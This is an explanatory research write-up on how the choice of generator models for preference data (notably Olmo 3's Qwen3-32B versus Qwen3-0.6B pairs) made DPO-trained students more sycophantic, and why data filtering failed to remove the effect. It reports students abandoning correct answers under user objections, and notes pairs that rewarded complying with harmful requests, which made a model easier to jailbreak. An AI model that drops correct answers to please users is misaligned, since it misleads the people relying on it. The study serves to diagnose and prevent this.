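| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% | 17.9% |

Reversing the labels is a true experiment because the text stays the same. It shows that the direction of the contrast, not the prompts alone, changed the student's behaviour. The effect could be very large. Reversing the original Qwen pair cut the rate from 38.1% to 0.6%, about 12 points below the student's starting rate.

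However, that student was also less accurate, scoring 39.3% on MMLU compared with 57.7% for the student trained on the original labels. About a fifth of its replies contained no readable answer within the 16-token limit, mostly because it had picked up the smaller model's wordy style. Even among the readable replies, only half were correct.

### What the correlation can show

Reversing the labels reverses every difference between two models at once, including ability, response length and tone, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The correlation also can't show that the students learned sycophancy itself rather than some other trait that usually comes with it.

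Size is the obvious alternative explanation, since larger models often had higher rates. Two pairs in the table can separate the explanations because the larger model gave up fewer correct answers than the smaller one, but their results conflict. With OLMo 2, the student's rate was higher when the smaller, more sycophantic 7B model wrote the chosen responses, as the log-ratio predicts. With Qwen3-14B and 4B, the student's rate was much higher when the less sycophantic 14B model wrote them, as size would predict.

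The fit also depends heavily on one generator, Qwen3-0.6B, which had by far the lowest rate. It appears in six of the 16 pairs, counting the original pair, and those six have all the extreme ratios. In a fit to the other ten, the log-ratio accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The log-ratio is therefore a reasonable warning sign when two generators differ enormously, but it is of little use for pairs whose rates are within a factor of two or three.

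Qwen3-0.6B's low rate may not reflect firmness either. When the user named a wrong answer, it gave in 59% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen3-32B (54%). A very small model might resist a vague objection only because it repeats its last answer. If so, the student may have learned from the contrast to reconsider its answers when challenged, which would be useful when it had been wrong.

### Other losses and another student

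The effect also appeared when Blank and colleagues trained the same student with six other losses that contrast chosen with rejected responses: KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of APO. The rates ranged from 32.4% to 44.5%, all above DPO's 31.6%. The 44.5% figure, from one version of APO, is unusable because that student often failed to give a readable answer. IPO's 42.4% is also doubtful because 27% of that student's second answers were unreadable.

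Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses raised the rate only to 21.3%. Imitation therefore accounted for some of the increase, but more than half depended on the rejected responses.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with Tülu-3-8B. They replaced the responses in its original, judge-ranked data with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. In a separate trial, they used the Olmo 3 Instruct data.

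| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B | Gave up a correct answer | Gave it up when the user named a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Original judged data | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B, same prompts | 27.0% | 59.7% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct data | 28.6% | 60.8% |

On the main test, the original data made the student slightly less sycophantic, while both new datasets more than doubled its rate of sycophancy. This is good evidence that the choice of generators mattered, because the student was the same throughout and one trial also kept the same prompts.

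When the user named a wrong answer, though, all three datasets made the student firmer, by 10 to 12 points. This kind of objection reverses the order of the two Qwen generators, and for Tülu it reverses the effect of training on their responses. The transfer Blank and colleagues found is therefore specific to vague objections, although they argue that naming a wrong answer doesn't affect their findings because it mostly preserves the ranking of the models.

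### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues found no examples that taught the unwanted habit, which is what a developer would normally look for. Only 4% of the Olmo 3 Instruct pairs are conversations with several turns. A keyword search followed by a check with a language model left 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact. In those pairs, the user was usually asking for an update to something the model had missed, and neither response gave up a correct answer.

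To check whether the data had instead taught agreement in general, the researchers had a judge score how far each response endorsed the user's opinion. Chosen and rejected responses endorsed it about equally often (5.9% and 6.4% of cases). When only one response in a pair endorsed the opinion, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time if the opinion was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Taken individually, the pairs trained the student to agree with users who were right and correct those who were wrong.

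The researchers next tried to find the responsible pairs using the model's activations. They measured how DPO had changed the activations on the test questions. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, then removed the pairs whose difference was closest in direction to that change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but here removing 60,000 had little effect.

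A second method scored pairs by how well they matched a system prompt telling the model to yield to social pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised the rate less than three points more than training on 25,000 random pairs, and with Olmo 3's own settings there was no difference between the two. The same method did find pairs that made a student more sycophantic in an older dataset, Tülu 2.5.

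These failures make sense if almost every pair contributes a little. Students trained on random samples of the Qwen pairs gave up 14.3% of their correct answers after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 31.1% after 75,000. A filter that removes 60,000 of 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, far more than is needed to produce the full effect. To work, it would have to discard most of the data, and with it most of what the student was supposed to learn. The researchers tried only two ways of scoring the pairs, so a better filter might exist.

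Some side effects of the same data do come from identifiable examples. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, found that the Olmo 3 data made a model easier to jailbreak. According to Ai2 (2026), they traced part of this to pairs whose chosen response went along with a harmful request while the rejected one discouraged it. Labeling responses by source would produce such a pair whenever the larger model complied and the smaller one refused, although Ai2 does not identify which kind of pair was responsible. A filter can catch these pairs because the fault is visible in the text.

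Bhalla and colleagues also tested alternatives to filtering. They wrote traits such as overconfidence into 5% of the training data, then tried to stop the student from learning them. Removing the relevant tokens was less reliable for broad traits. Three other methods worked more consistently: asking for the trait in the training prompt, so that the student did not learn it as a general habit; pushing the model's activations towards the trait during training; and subtracting a score for the trait from the reward. None of these three methods requires identifying the examples that contain the trait. But the trait was obvious in the altered responses, which may make it easier to suppress than a trait that isn't visible in any single response.

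### Choosing generators for more than quality

Choosing Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B gave the Olmo 3 developers a wide quality gap in reasoning. It also brought in every other average difference between the two models, and a student can learn any of them, including differences in how the models behave in situations the data never covers. The length filter dealt with one measurable difference, but the developers could not have filtered out a habit they hadn't thought to measure.

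Testing the generators beforehand takes little compute, since it means running two existing models without any training. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing generators with similar rates of sycophantic agreement, in practice by having a judge select responses from a large pool. The student's rate can still rise when the generators' rates are similar. Qwen3-14B and 4B were within two points of each other, yet preferring the larger model's responses nearly doubled the student's rate. The half of the Olmo 3 data selected by a judge came from 23 models and still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%, perhaps because the more capable models that win such comparisons also tend to be more sycophantic.
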